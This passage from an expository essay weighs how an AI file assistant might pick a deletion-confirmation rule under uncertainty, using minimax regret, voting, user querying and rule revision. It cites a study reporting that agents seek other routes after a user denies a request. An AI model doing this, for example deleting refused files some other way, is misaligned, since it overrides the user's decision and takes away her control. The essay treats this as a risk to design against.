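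The same reasoning applies to an engineer who wrote SESSION after considering only sessions in which a user confirms and the assistant immediately deletes one file. All four candidates allow those sessions, so her choice of SESSION is no evidence against the other three. The assistant should treat *cdd* and *cnd* as open questions, even though SESSION clearly allows both.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this caution makes their robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would steer around a giant pot of gold. Their method also needs the possibilities it considers to include the right reward function, or one close to it. It assumes that the designer's mistakes are random, so it would go wrong if an engineer always erred on the side of strictness.

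### Choosing without knowing *w*

An engineer who can assign probabilities to the candidates or to *w* can pick the rule with the lowest expected cost. Each rule's cost rises linearly with *w*, so only the average value of *w* matters. Suppose she thinks *w* lies between 1 and 20 and has no other information. Two reasonable ways to express that ignorance lead to different rules. If she treats every value as equally likely, the average is 10.5 and IMMEDIATE has the lowest expected cost. If she treats every doubling as equally likely, so that *w* is as likely to be between 1 and 2 as between 10 and 20, the average is about 6.3 and RUN has the lowest expected cost.

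Minimax regret does not use probabilities. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) defines the regret of a choice as how much worse it does than the best choice would have done, given the true values. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret, over all the values still considered possible, is smallest. The figures below use the cost functions from the invented office. Each rule's largest regret falls at one end of the range, so only the two ends need checking.

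| Candidate | Regret if *w* = 1 | Regret if *w* = 20 | Largest regret, *w* from 1 to 20 | Largest regret, *w* from 1 to 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SESSION | 0 | 1,765 | 1,765 | 1,650 |
| IMMEDIATE | 420 | 0 | **420** | 420 |
| COUNT | 320 | 1,325 | 1,325 | 1,250 |
| RUN | 100 | 440 | 440 | **400** |

If *w* can be anywhere from 1 to 20, the engineer should choose IMMEDIATE, whose loss is at most 420 greater than any other candidate's. If she lowers the upper limit to 19, the choice changes to RUN. She probably picked 20 because it is a round number, so she should not put much faith in a decision that depends on it. SESSION and COUNT do badly with either limit, so the method is more helpful for excluding them than for choosing between IMMEDIATE and RUN.

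Regan and Boutilier contrast minimax regret with maximin, which picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Maximin tends to be more conservative. If *w* is between 1 and 10, RUN costs at most 575 and IMMEDIATE always costs 535, so maximin selects IMMEDIATE. IMMEDIATE costs 40 less than RUN if *w* is 10, but 320 more if *w* is 1. Minimax regret selects RUN, whose largest regret is 100.

Regret also helps the engineer decide what to ask. If the answer to "is losing a file worse than nine needless prompts?" is yes, IMMEDIATE is best for every remaining value of *w*. If the answer is no, the engineer chooses RUN, whose largest regret is 100. The engineer can make a good decision without knowing most of what the user values. In a simulation of dividing computing resources between two servers, Regan and Boutilier reduced regret almost to zero by asking about 12% of the possible combinations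 of state and action. Questions chosen with maximin covered 68% and led to worse policies.

### Value systems without a common scale

The calculations above were possible because *w* expresses lost files in the same unit as prompts. Suppose instead that the engineer is unsure which of two value systems is right. CONVENIENCE cares about saving the user's time, and PERMISSION cares about whether she agreed. For a doubtful deletion, the two systems assign these values:

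| Action | CONVENIENCE | PERMISSION | PERMISSION plus 10 | PERMISSION times 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete | 10 | 4 | 14 | 40 |
| ask first | 8 | 5 | 15 | 50 |

The last three columns express the same preference, since asking is better in each. But maximin does not treat them the same way. With the original numbers, it recommends asking, which has a worst value of 5 against 4 for deleting. Once 10 is added to PERMISSION's numbers, it recommends deleting, which has a worst value of 10 against 8 for asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues addressed this problem in their cautious robot by measuring rewards from a common reference point, such as the robot's starting state.

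Minimax regret depends only on differences, so it recommends deleting whether or not 10 is added. But multiplying PERMISSION's numbers by ten raises the regret of deleting from 1 to 10, and minimax regret then recommends asking. Expected value also switches from deleting to asking if each system has a probability of one half. Neither system determines how many of its units equal one unit of the other.

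One could stipulate that the gap between the best and worst action is the same size in every system, which produces an exact tie in this example. But this gives each system equal weight even when little is at stake under that system, and somebody who thinks unauthorised deletion is a grave wrong will not accept the stipulation.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, object to this approach's assumption that one option must always be better than another, worse or exactly equal. In their view, the philosopher William MacAskill makes the same assumption in proposing that people who are unsure which moral theory is right score options by how appropriate they are.

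### Asking the user, and what it costs

If the assistant doesn't know what the user wants, it can ask her, and it only needs to ask about cases where the candidates disagree. IMMEDIATE amounts to asking about every disputed deletion. Asking about the rule often takes fewer prompts. Suppose the 400 *cdd* sessions came from 200 users, and the 40 unwanted second deletions all came from users who always mean one click to cover one file. Asking each user once whether a click covers one file or several takes 200 prompts and prevents all 40 losses, so it is worthwhile if *w* is above 5. Asking at every second deletion is worthwhile only if *w* is above 9. But if the same person means different things on different days, a single question won't be enough.

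Some coding assistants already let users choose something close to SESSION. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish approving one action from granting permission for a session or longer.

Her approvals may reveal little about her preferences, though. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and finds that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users turn on a mode that allows everything because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt was uninformative, for instance because it showed a command but not its effect on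 the files. Needless prompts may therefore make users' later answers less reliable.

The obvious response is to ask fewer and better questions. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts could show whether an action is reversible and require extra confirmation if it isn't. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe an agent that changes only what the user has explicitly permitted and uses minimax regret to choose its questions. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, they look for the fewest questions needed to either find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

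Suppose the assistant can free enough disk space by deleting the downloads folder, or by deleting both the old backups and the video cache. If the user refuses to give up the downloads and the backups, neither plan is possible, so asking about the video cache would be pointless. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents look for other ways to proceed after a user denies a request, so the assistant also needs to interpret a refusal carefully. If the user refused because she wants to keep her holiday videos, the assistant should not delete them some other way.

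### When the candidates are on a par

Sometimes the user understands both candidates, has all the figures, and still finds neither better. If they were equally good, she might toss a coin. She can test whether they are by imagining a version of RUN with one fewer needless prompt, which would have to be better than IMMEDIATE if RUN and IMMEDIATE were exactly equal for her. If this tiny improvement doesn't help her decide, the two were not equal.

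The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par". They are comparable because they matter to a similar degree, but they are valuable in such different ways that neither is better and they are not equal. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019), an earlier version of their paper, quotes a passage in which Chang holds that a person can then create a new reason by committing herself to some feature of one option. The user might decide to be someone who looks at each file before it goes, and choose IMMEDIATE on that ground, even though it was not the better option before she made that commitment.

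Chang had a single person's choice in mind. Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to AI systems, which affect many people with different interests and unequal power, so the choice becomes political. The engineer's commitment to careful checking gives her a reason to choose IMMEDIATE for her own files, but it is hard to see why it should bind anyone else.

Their earlier version discusses a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition system. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photographs of members of Congress with arrest photographs, and reported false matches, 40% of which were of people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set a lower confidence threshold than Amazon recommends for such a sensitive task. Further tests could establish the error rate at every threshold, but they could not settle the underlying disagreement that Dobbe and colleagues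 identify, over whether "safe" means that the system works as agreed with its customers or that it protects people who were not part of that agreement.

Dobbe and colleagues recommend that developers give the people affected ways to object throughout a system's development, and ways to leave the system later. If no agreement is possible, not building the system should remain an option. For the file assistant, that would mean leaving out the delete function. Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge a tension between including enough people and reaching a decision, and their framework helps more with including people than with deciding. The discussion has to stop at some point, and people need to know beforehand how that will happen.

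### Voting on a rule for a shared folder

Users with separate files can each have their own rule, but three colleagues who share a folder need a common one. Suppose they differ only in *w*, how bad they think it is to lose a file, which is 1 for Ada, 5 for Ben and 12 for Cleo. With the figures from the invented office, Ada prefers SESSION, then RUN, then IMMEDIATE. Ben prefers RUN, then IMMEDIATE, then SESSION, and Cleo prefers IMMEDIATE, then RUN, then SESSION. RUN beats each of the others by two votes to one, so the three can choose it by majority vote without agreeing on *w*.

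This can fail if they care about different things. Suppose Cleo decides that RUN is the worst, because an unrelated event can change what her click covers, whereas SESSION is at least predictable. A majority now prefers SESSION to RUN (Ada and Cleo), RUN to IMMEDIATE (Ada and Ben), and IMMEDIATE to SESSION (Ben and Cleo). If they vote on two rules first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the result.

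Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, has dealt with such cycles since Condorcet described them in the eighteenth century. Developers face the same problem when they train an AI system on the judgments of many people, because a reward function gives each option a single number and so cannot represent a cycle. Training has to override some of the preferences that form the cycle, and the people who hold them may never learn that the cycle existed.

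No voting rule removes this difficulty entirely, but colleagues can agree on the procedure before they know whom it favours. They may also want to limit what a majority can decide. Two people with old screenshots in the folder could outvote a third whose thesis is there, so it would be reasonable to let her veto any rule for her own files.

### Recording the choice so that people can revise it

Whoever makes the choice should write down the candidates they considered, the cases where those candidates differ, the reasons for the decision and who had the authority to make it. The record should also state what would reopen the question. For example, if the colleagues adopt RUN assuming that *w* is 5, letting one click cover a second deletion is worthwhile only while fewer than one in six of those second deletions are unwanted. The share was one in ten in the invented office, but if a later sample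 puts it at one in four, they should reconsider.

Revision can also cause problems. A user who is used to one click covering a run of files may be annoyed if the assistant starts to ask about each one. If the change goes the other way, she may lose files before she notices it. Designers therefore need to know which changes leave earlier decisions intact. Censi and colleagues prove that three changes to a rulebook preserve every strict preference it already implies: ranking two rules that had no ranking, merging rules of equal rank in a suitable way, and adding a new rule at the bottom. A regulator could fix the most important priorities and let manufacturers fill in the rest. Adding a rule such as PER-FILE at the top can reverse earlier decisions, so the people who agreed to the old rulebook should have a say before the change takes effect.
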